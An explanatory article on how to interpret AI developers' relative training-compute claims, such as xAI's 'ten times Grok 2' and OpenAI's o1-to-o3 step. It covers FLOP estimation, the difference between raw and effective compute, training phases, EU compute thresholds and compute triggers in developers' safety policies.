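# How to interpret AI developers' relative compute claims, such as "ten times the previous model"

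## What does a relative compute claim say, and why do analysts rely on it?

A relative compute claim is an AI developer's statement that one model used some multiple of the computation used for another. Elon Musk made one when he announced that xAI, his AI company, had pretrained its language model Grok 3 with "10X more compute than Grok 2". Most leading developers no longer publish how much computation their models use, so such a ratio is often the only number available to outsiders. Analysts multiply the ratio by the other model's known or estimated compute, and the result enters public databases as an estimate of the undisclosed figure.

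### Training compute and how to calculate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Conventions for counting FLOP differ a little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, describes typical conventions on its methods page, *Estimation*. It counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, and a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

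There are two standard ways to arrive at such a figure. One of them needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter for every token:

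training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, the formula should count only the active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the active count to calculate 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter would overstate the total about thirtyfold.

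The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for memory and for one another. Apertus, a fully open model from a group of Swiss research institutions, is one example. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main run of the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the model's successor, gives the peak speed of these chips as 989 trillion FLOP per second. In its first training stage, the successor ran at 33% utilisation and processed tokens at nearly the same speed per chip as the original. At that utilisation, 6 million GPU-hours come to about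 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* puts the total at 6.74 × 10²⁴, and the formula with parameters and tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴.

Such close agreement depends on knowing the utilisation. The successor's utilisation was only 20% in a later stage, and at that rate the same 6 million hours would give 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%, and prefers to count operations from the model's size and data when the developer has published enough information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover both methods, and allow developers to use any method whose result is accurate to within 30%.

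### The phases of training

Developers train a model in several phases, and each phase has its own compute.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and has historically been the largest. The model learns to predict the next token by training on trillions of tokens. Afterward, it has broad knowledge and fluent language, but no particular tendency to answer questions.

Reasoning training, which comes later, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. The model has to write out its attempts before they can be scored, so part of the computation goes into producing text.

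Other post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns to favour the answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. Apertus 1.5 went through all these phases. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI described only pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of preference training.

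### How the figures disappeared

In 2022, a reader could still check a relative compute claim against published figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* said Google's PaLM used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and listed 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM and 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3, a ratio of 7.96. The table containing these figures also listed parameters, tokens and FLOP for several other Google and DeepMind models.

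OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this practice. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The report still includes two plots with training compute on the horizontal axis, which show how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models. One plot shows loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (here, OpenAI's own code), and the other shows success on programming problems. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute for the loss forecast and at most a thousandth for the programming forecast.

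OpenAI could publish these plots without revealing a single absolute number because it scaled the axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. A small model at 0.0001 used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, whatever that was. The forecast loses nothing by this. OpenAI's curve for the loss has the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are constants that come from the fit. Dividing every value of C by GPT-4's compute changes only the constant a. The steepness b and the floor c stay as they were, and so does every predicted loss. An outsider can therefore judge the forecast in full and still have no idea how many operations GPT-4 took. The plots are relative compute claims in graphical form, with an undisclosed model as the baseline.

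Developers have disclosed even less since then. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, traces a decline from a long research paper on GPT-3 to scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards (safety documents that accompany a release) for the GPT-5 series. Disclosure has also declined at other companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and xAI tied for last with 14. AI21 Labs disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

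### What a complete claim would state

To turn a multiple into a number of operations, a reader needs six pieces of information.

The first is the quantity that the developer multiplied. "Compute" can mean raw compute (the operations actually performed), chip-hours, or effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods. Newer chips perform more operations per hour, so when the hardware changes, the increase in chip-hours differs from the increase in operations.

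The claim would also have to name the training phases it covers, because that choice can change the multiple a lot. Apertus 1.5's developers, for example, took the finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, which had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and continued pretraining it on about 2 trillion more. Judging by tokens alone, the new round of pretraining used about 0.13 times the compute of the old one. If the inherited pretraining is included, the multiple is about 1.13. Either number is a fair answer to how Apertus 1.5 compares with its predecessor.

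A developer's compute claim may refer to the final training run, the capacity of the cluster, or everything the project used, including experiments and failed attempts. Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU-hours in the main pretraining runs of Apertus 1.5, while the project's allocation was 9 million. Wan and colleagues use one indicator for the final training run and another for compute including research and development.

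A relative compute claim needs to identify both models exactly, because one name often covers a family of models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists eight sizes of GPT-3, and the largest took about 1,400 times the compute of the smallest. Meta avoided this ambiguity when it compared its 405-billion-parameter model with the largest version of Llama 2. A claim made before the new model's release may also become outdated, because the developer may train the model further.

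Finally, the developer may have measured the figure, rounded it or only planned it. People use "ten times" and "an order of magnitude" loosely, sometimes for anything from about five to twenty times, and a plan can change before the training run ends.

Musk's sentence is a good test of the list because it is more specific than many. Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes it in full: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2."

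| Item | What Musk's sentence provides |
|---|---|
| Quantity multiplied | Blank. "Compute" has no unit. |
| Phases covered | Pretraining for Grok 3. For Grok 2, blank: the comparison could be with its pretraining or with all its training. |
| Scope | Blank, though a finished pretraining suggests a single run. |
| Baseline model | Grok 2, without a version or a compute figure. |
| New model | Grok 3, named in the sentence before, and not yet released. |
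| Status | Complete, so not a plan. Whether 10 is measured or rounded is blank. |

The word "pretraining" limits the claim to one stage of training, but it is lost when people shorten the quotation to its last six words. A reader of the short version could easily apply the factor of ten to all of Grok 3's training, including whatever reasoning training xAI did after Musk's post. The multiplier is also imprecise, since "10X more" literally means eleven times as much, although almost everyone reads it as ten.

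Shilov inferred from the timing that xAI had trained Grok 3 on Colossus, its cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is plausible, but Musk did not write it. Shilov also noted that xAI had not widely disclosed what it trained Grok 2 on, so analysts have to estimate the baseline before they can multiply it by ten.

### Where the estimates end up

Researchers use estimates based on relative compute claims to study trends. Epoch AI based its figures for Grok 2 and Grok 3 partly on statements by xAI and Musk. In a separate analysis of how long developers train their models, Epoch AI included only models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they were released, which left 38 with usable data. It projected that frontier training runs would reach about nine months by around 2027, and it expects runs longer than that not to be worthwhile. Because compute estimates determine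 which models are in the sample, a misread multiple can distort the trend in training time.

Legal thresholds make it more important to know how much compute a model used. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as having "high impact capabilities", unless shown otherwise, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is then classed as having systemic risk. A developer can calculate its own total from internal records, but outsiders have to estimate which models exceed the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models that probably did and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out.

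In one of the 33 cases, Inflection AI stated that its model Inflection-2.5 had used "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 40% of that is 8.4 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 10²⁵ because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, for which Inflection AI had published that figure. The ratio alone is not enough to tell whether Inflection-2.5 crossed the threshold. It could have done so if GPT-4 took a fifth more compute than Epoch AI estimates, or if Inflection AI left fine-tuning out of its 40%.

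## Is the multiple raw operations or effective compute?

Musk's "10X more compute" and Inflection AI's "40% of the compute of GPT-4" most plainly refer to raw compute, but either could refer to effective compute, which also counts gains from better training methods. A model can have ten times the effective compute of its predecessor with only three times as many operations, or even with the same number. An analyst who mistakes one measure for the other will get the wrong FLOP figure for the newer model, even if the older model's figure is well known.

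### What effective compute measures

The definition is a single multiplication:

effective compute = raw compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which a better model design, training procedure or training text cuts the raw compute needed to reach the same result. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes effective compute as the amount of compute that would have given the same performance without these improvements.

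Suppose a developer trained its old model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its new one with 3 × 10²⁵, and that the old training method needs 3.3 times as many operations as the new one for the same result. Matching the new model with the old method would take 3 × 3.3 = 9.9 times the old model's compute, so the developer could truthfully announce ten times the effective compute. A reader who took this for raw compute would estimate that the new model used 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the real figure.

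A developer could also reach ten by using five times the operations with a twofold efficiency gain, or the same number of operations with a tenfold gain. Readers can't tell from the multiple alone which combination produced it.

### How to measure an efficiency gain

A developer first trains several models of different sizes with the old method and records the compute and final loss of each. It fits a curve to these points, often of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, which OpenAI used for GPT-4. Then it does the same with the new method and draws both curves on one plot, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis.

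If the new method is better, its curve lies to the left of the old one because it reaches any given loss with less compute. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal factors, so the horizontal gap between the curves represents the efficiency gain.

In the simplest case, the two curves share the same steepness b and the same floor c, and differ only in the constant a. Write a₁ and C₁ for the old method's constant and compute, and a₂ and C₂ for the new method's. At equal loss,

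a₁C₁ᵇ = a₂C₂ᵇ

and therefore

efficiency gain = C₁ / C₂ = (a₂ / a₁)^(1/b)

The exponent b is negative because loss falls as compute rises. With an illustrative value of b = −0.05, a 3.3-fold gain corresponds to a₂/a₁ = 0.942, which means the new method has removed about 6% of the loss above the floor. Because the curves are so flat, small differences or errors in loss produce large changes in the compute multiple. If the developer misjudges the loss above the floor by 1%, the estimated efficiency gain changes by about 22%.

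### Why the gain is not a single number

The size of an efficiency gain depends on which older method the new one is compared with. The same training method might be 3 times as efficient as last year's and 30 times as efficient as one from several years ago. A claim about effective compute is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the older method.

The result also depends on what the developer tests. Loss on ordinary text is a common choice, but some improvements barely affect it while making a model much better at useful tasks. Redwood Research cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 3 a year. Its own best guess for tasks such as programming without supervision is a factor of 4.5. It also says that gains in competition mathematics and programming have been much larger than in other subjects. A developer can therefore get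 a higher multiple by testing the subjects where its methods have improved most.

The efficiency gain from a better algorithm can also depend on how much compute is used. A 2026 essay on software progress in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, which carries its authors' own views, explains effective compute with two parallel lines, which represent a gain that is the same at every scale. It then shows why real curves need not be parallel. Its main example comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

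If the curves continued in the same way, the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be more than 20,000. A straight line through the two points above gives about 14,000, so the estimate depends on the method of extrapolation. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so both estimates extrapolate by a factor of at least 100,000. Epoch AI warns that the pattern might change with scale.

If the old and new methods' curves of loss against compute are not parallel, the compute gap between them depends on the loss at which it is measured. A developer that claims to match the old result with less compute measures the gap at the old model's loss, which both methods have reached. Effective compute requires the gap at the new model's loss. Nobody may have trained a model that good with the old method, in which case the developer has to extrapolate the old curve. Suppose the gap is threefold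 at the old loss and fivefold at the new one. If the new model used three times as many operations as the old one, it has 15 times the effective compute, but a reader who knew only about the threefold gap would calculate nine.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, is an extreme case. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and distillation does not help a developer surpass its best existing model.

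The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is that training methods overall become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Published estimates for pretraining alone are mostly several-fold a year, with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. These numbers are rough. At tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which is hard to believe because the two designs don't differ that much.

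According to the essay, much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, and the rest may come largely from a few changes that improve efficiency more as models grow. In the comparison with the LSTM, the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the total. If that is right, a developer that increases its raw compute also raises its efficiency gain, so the two factors in the formula are not independent.

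Even a range this wide helps in interpreting a claim. Suppose a developer says that its new model has ten times the effective compute of one trained a year earlier. At Epoch AI's best guess, better methods would explain the whole increase, and the new model would have used no more operations than the old one. At the two ends of the 80% range, it would have used five times as many operations or a fifth as many.

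### Effective compute in safety policies

Developers have used effective compute in policies that commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to run these tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The policy defines effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to track it through measures of capability such as loss on a test set. The definition gives no baseline date for the improvements, so an outsider could not have calculated the multiple.

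Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, Anthropic would design the warning tests to trigger at 10. A model that narrowly passed at 9.9 units would face its next test no later than 39.6, and would trigger the warning then, well before it reached 60.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Such a breakthrough should raise effective compute anyway, so by listing it separately OpenAI avoided relying on the multiple alone. Under the same framework, a model would reach the "critical" danger level if, for example, it could find and confirm a twofold improvement in compute efficiency by itself. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at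 every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Raw compute would have been a poor trigger for these tests, because a model can become more dangerous through better methods alone. Redwood Research expected raw compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year and methods to improve about 4.5-fold, so effective compute would grow nearly 16-fold. At that pace, a developer would have reached OpenAI's multiple in about three months, Anthropic's in six and Google DeepMind's in eight. If Anthropic had counted only raw compute, its fourfold interval would have lasted more than a year.

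Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved away from fixed multiples. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024 but dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set one precisely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

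The concept of effective compute still appears in an Anthropic footnote about the pace of AI progress. In its hypothetical example, compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which Anthropic calls a ninefold "effective scaleup". If progress were twice as fast, two years of it would happen in one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. Few developers separate the two factors this clearly when they announce a model.

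OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also replaced its twofold compute trigger. It now covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. The change log does not mention the old trigger, but OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before, which would make a trigger based on training compute less reliable.

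Google DeepMind has published several newer versions of its framework. The process in Google DeepMind (2025) still starts with early-warning evaluations and adds wider assessments of a model's capabilities and of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

Laws, by contrast, set thresholds in raw operations. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the computation a developer actually used. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its successor took three times as much, but the developer reports a tenfold increase in effective compute. The successor used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but an analyst who applied the tenfold multiple would wrongly put it above the threshold, at 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on legal compute thresholds, while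 its separate *Preparedness Framework* does not.

### OpenAI Japan's "100 times"

In September 2024, OpenAI Japan described a future model as "100 times" GPT-4. The number could refer to raw compute, effective compute or some idea of overall performance, which would not be a compute claim. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 100 times the raw compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the number meant effective compute, and better methods supplied a factor of ten, the model would need only 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

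For a model that was due soon, growth rates make it more plausible that the 100 referred to effective compute. At Redwood Research's rates, effective compute grows a hundredfold in about 20 months, while raw compute takes about three years and eight months. GPT-4 was about a year and a half old when OpenAI Japan made its statement. But growth rates only suggest what was feasible, and can't establish what the speaker meant. Without an explanation that the 100 refers to raw operations, an analyst should not multiply GPT-4's FLOP by 100.

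### The same result for less compute

Some developers instead state how much less compute they need to match an older model. Meta has made such a claim for Muse Spark, using its earlier Llama 4 Maverick as the reference. These claims describe efficiency gains and do not show how much compute the new model took.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows in detail how a developer can arrive at an effective-compute multiple. Magic, which builds coding models, announced in September 2026 that it could match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP. "Base" means the comparison covers the model after pretraining but before any reasoning training or other post-training.

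Magic trained models of four sizes with its new recipe, the largest with 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fitted a curve to their losses. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, because per-token losses are hard to compare between models that divide text into different tokens. It estimated its rivals' compute at six operations per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 48.9 billion active parameters by Magic's count and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On private code, Magic's fitted curve reaches the same loss as DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 48 times less compute.

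The multiple varied widely with the test text and the rival:

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× | 16× | 22× |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127× | 58× | 15× |

The headline figure of 50 is close to the results for code and for research papers as a whole. Other choices of text would have given a figure of 20 or 120. Another AI model, Kimi K3, wrote the worked solutions, so a low loss on them partly reflects how well a model predicts Kimi K3's style.

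Magic's measurement does not depend on a long extrapolation like the one for the LSTM, because all the points Magic read off its curve lie within the range of sizes it had trained. But Magic had only a single DeepSeek V4 Pro model to compare with, not a curve for DeepSeek's method, so nobody can tell from this whether the gain would grow or shrink at other sizes.

A model can also match a rival's base model on loss but perform worse than the finished product. Magic used 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that roughly matches the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on code. After a short round of reasoning training, Magic's model solved 31% of a set of unpublished competition problems, compared with 65% for the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic presumes its rivals used far more compute for reasoning training.

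The largest model that Magic trained with its new recipe used about a sixth of the operations that DeepSeek V4 Pro took. If the 48-fold gain on code held at that size, Magic's model would have about eight times the effective compute of V4 Pro. A developer comparing the two could therefore report a decrease or an increase in compute, depending on whether the figure was for raw operations or effective compute.

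Magic also cites efficiency gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Muse Spark, neither of which it tested. By Magic's count, Kimi K2 took 2.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a 2.5-fold gain means that Kimi K3's recipe could match Kimi K2 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain would be the same whether Moonshot, which made both Kimi models, used that amount on Kimi K3 or many times more.

The 3.3-fold figure for Muse Spark is relative to Kimi K2, so it can't replace Meta's own comparison, which is with Llama 4 Maverick. A reader also can't safely divide Magic's lead over Kimi K2 by 3.3 to find its lead over Muse Spark. That would work only if both gains were measured on similar test text at a similar level of loss, and Magic's own results for Kimi K2 range from 16-fold to 108-fold.

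### Wording that points to one sense or the other

The most useful clue is whether the claim specifies equal performance. "Ten times fewer FLOP for the same performance" describes an efficiency gain, even though it mentions operations. "Ten times more FLOP", with no mention of equal performance, describes the size of a training run.

| Wording | Likely meaning | Strength of the clue |
|---|---|---|
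| "Effective compute" or "effective scaleup" | Effective compute | Very strong |
| "Ten times the FLOP" or "ten times the operations" | Raw compute | Strong |
| "The same performance with ten times less compute" | Efficiency gain | Strong |
| "Ten times more compute than" an older model | Raw compute | Moderate |
| "Ten times the computational efficiency" | Efficiency gain, of an unclear kind | Weak |
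| "100 times" an older model, with no noun | Unclear | None |

Readers can have only moderate confidence that "more compute" means more raw operations. That is the phrase's ordinary meaning, and a developer that wants credit for better methods can use the standard term "effective compute". But people inside AI companies are used to thinking in effective compute and may drop the adjective when they speak in public. The raw-operations reading is safer when the same statement mentions chips or a cluster, since better algorithms do not add hardware.

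"Efficiency" is also ambiguous. It can mean better training methods, which reduce the number of operations needed, or better use of the chips, which gets more operations out of each hour. OpenAI's phrase "computational efficiency" for GPT-4.5 and xAI's claim of a sixfold efficiency gain could each refer to either. The size of the claimed gain helps a little in telling which is meant. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% utilisation, so going from 30% to 50% would increase operations per hour by a factor of only about 1.7. A claimed sixfold or tenfold gain must come mostly from something else, such as better methods, newer chips or arithmetic with less precise numbers.

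## Which training phases does the multiple cover?

A developer can use ten times as much compute as before in one training phase and leave the others unchanged. The phase multiple is then ten, but the total multiple, which covers all phases of the final training run, may be only slightly above one. The best-documented example is OpenAI's step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models.

### OpenAI's tenfold step from o1 to o3

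When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Inference-time reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. It uses compute whenever someone uses the model, so it is not part of training. The heading above the sentence is "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning", which suggests that "training compute" means compute for reasoning training. A reader who sees the phrase without its heading could easily think it covers all phases of training.

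OpenAI also showed a chart in its launch livestream that plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the points as o1's progress over three orders of magnitude of compute, followed by o3's over one more. Across all four, the score rises from about 26% to 88%. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured.

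Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis almost certainly measures reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of the final o3's compute. Ord puts the pretraining of models like o3 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, so if the axis showed total compute, that early version would have had only about 10²¹ FLOP for all its training, including pretraining. That is about one three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Leading models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with so little training should have solved almost nothing.

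If the axis shows only reasoning training, the early score is easy to explain, because the model had finished pretraining and was near the start of reinforcement learning. Other pretrained models had similar scores. The fully pretrained GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model called R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

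OpenAI's 2024 post also describes o1 as improving with "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)". This is the most direct evidence of what OpenAI means by training compute in its charts of reasoning models, though the post predates o3.

### What would defeat the argument

Epoch AI's argument would fail if a model could score about 25% on AIME after only 10²¹ FLOP of training in total. Small models that specialise in mathematics come closest. In a table in *DeepSearch* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scores 8% on AIME 2024. A version with added reinforcement learning scores 20%. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size on about 110 billion tokens takes 10²¹ FLOP, and developers usually pretrain on trillions of tokens. The example therefore doesn't show that a model can get near 25% with only 10²¹ FLOP.

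Distillation could explain some of the difference, because the small model's total excludes the stronger model's compute. Leaked test problems could also raise a weak model's score. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with its tests, but acknowledged that this misses paraphrased problems.

Epoch AI also argues that, under the total-compute reading, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining. This argument is weaker than the one from the AIME score, because developers do train series of small models to predict a large one's performance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It would be stranger if OpenAI had given such models reasoning training, labeled them o1 and found that they solved a quarter of the AIME problems.

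*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also describes the step from o1 to o3 as a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, but it cites OpenAI for this, so it is not independent evidence. A talk by Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, is more informative. According to a Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), Roberts showed GPT-4o's compute as all pretraining, with some reinforcement learning added for o1 and perhaps a bit more for o3. He called the picture schematic, so the bar sizes should not be read as measurements, but it supports the view that the tenfold increase was in reasoning training.

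### From a phase multiple to a total multiple

To convert the claim, let P be the compute for pretraining, and suppose that the older model's reasoning training took a share r of that amount. Its total was then

P + rP = P(1 + r)

The newer model has the same pretraining but m times as much reasoning training, for a total of

P + mrP = P(1 + mr)

Dividing the second total by the first removes P:

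total multiple = (1 + mr) / (1 + r)

The result depends heavily on r, the older model's share. The table also includes phase multiples of 5 and 20, since people sometimes use "order of magnitude" loosely enough to cover them.

| Older model's reasoning training, as a share of pretraining (r) | Total multiple if m = 5 | Total multiple if m = 10 | Total multiple if m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
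| 0.05 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 2.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 10.50 |

At r = 0.01, a tenfold increase in reasoning training adds 9% to total compute. An analyst who multiplied the older model's total by ten would overestimate the newer model's total by a factor of about nine. At r = 0.2, the factor would be four.

The formula also works in reverse. If OpenAI had meant a tenfold increase in total compute, with the same pretraining, reasoning training would have had to grow by a factor of 55 for an r of 0.2, or 910 for an r of 0.01. The size of that increase is another reason to doubt this reading, because OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1.

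The assumption that pretraining stayed the same is plausible for this pair, because SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. It also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so the assumption is less safe for later models. If pretraining grows by a factor p, the total multiple becomes (p + mr) / (1 + r). With r = 0.1 and a tenfold increase in reasoning training, the total multiple is 1.8 if pretraining stays the same and 3.6 if it triples.

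### How large was reasoning training?

OpenAI has not published r for o1, so analysts look to other reasoning models. Epoch AI's main comparison was with DeepSeek-R1, which has similar test scores to o1 and was unusually well documented. Ege Erdil had estimated in an earlier issue of Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and generated about 2 trillion tokens. R1 has 37 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six, so the arithmetic is

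8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, which makes r about 0.2.

DeepSeek's own figures give a much lower share for R1's post-training, 5.5% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, or 147,000 in all. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens for pretraining, which comes to 2.66 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, also gives a share of about 5%.

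Even with these figures, the share depends on which runs are counted as part of the model. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero alone, while R1's own run comes to about 1.5%. Including both makes sense if the aim is to count all the compute that contributed to R1, because DeepSeek designed R1 to inherit R1-Zero's reasoning abilities.

The share of operations was probably lower still. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 tokens after that. If every answer had reached its limit, the run would have produced about 211 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of Erdil's estimate for R1. At eight operations per active parameter per token, this comes to 6.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.9% of V3's pretraining. The eight-operation rule of thumb leaves out some computation, such as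 the extra needed for long texts, but most answers were probably well below the limit.

R1-Zero took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but perhaps 2% or less as many operations, probably because chips do fewer operations per hour when a model is generating text. Patel and Kourabi (2025) explain in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning needs fewer operations than pretraining but puts heavy demands on memory. They also describe chips sitting idle until the slowest answers finish. A developer that reports a share of chip-hours may therefore give a higher r than one that counts operations.

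Epoch AI also looked at two models with much smaller shares. Nvidia used 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Nvidia started from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so r is about 0.004.

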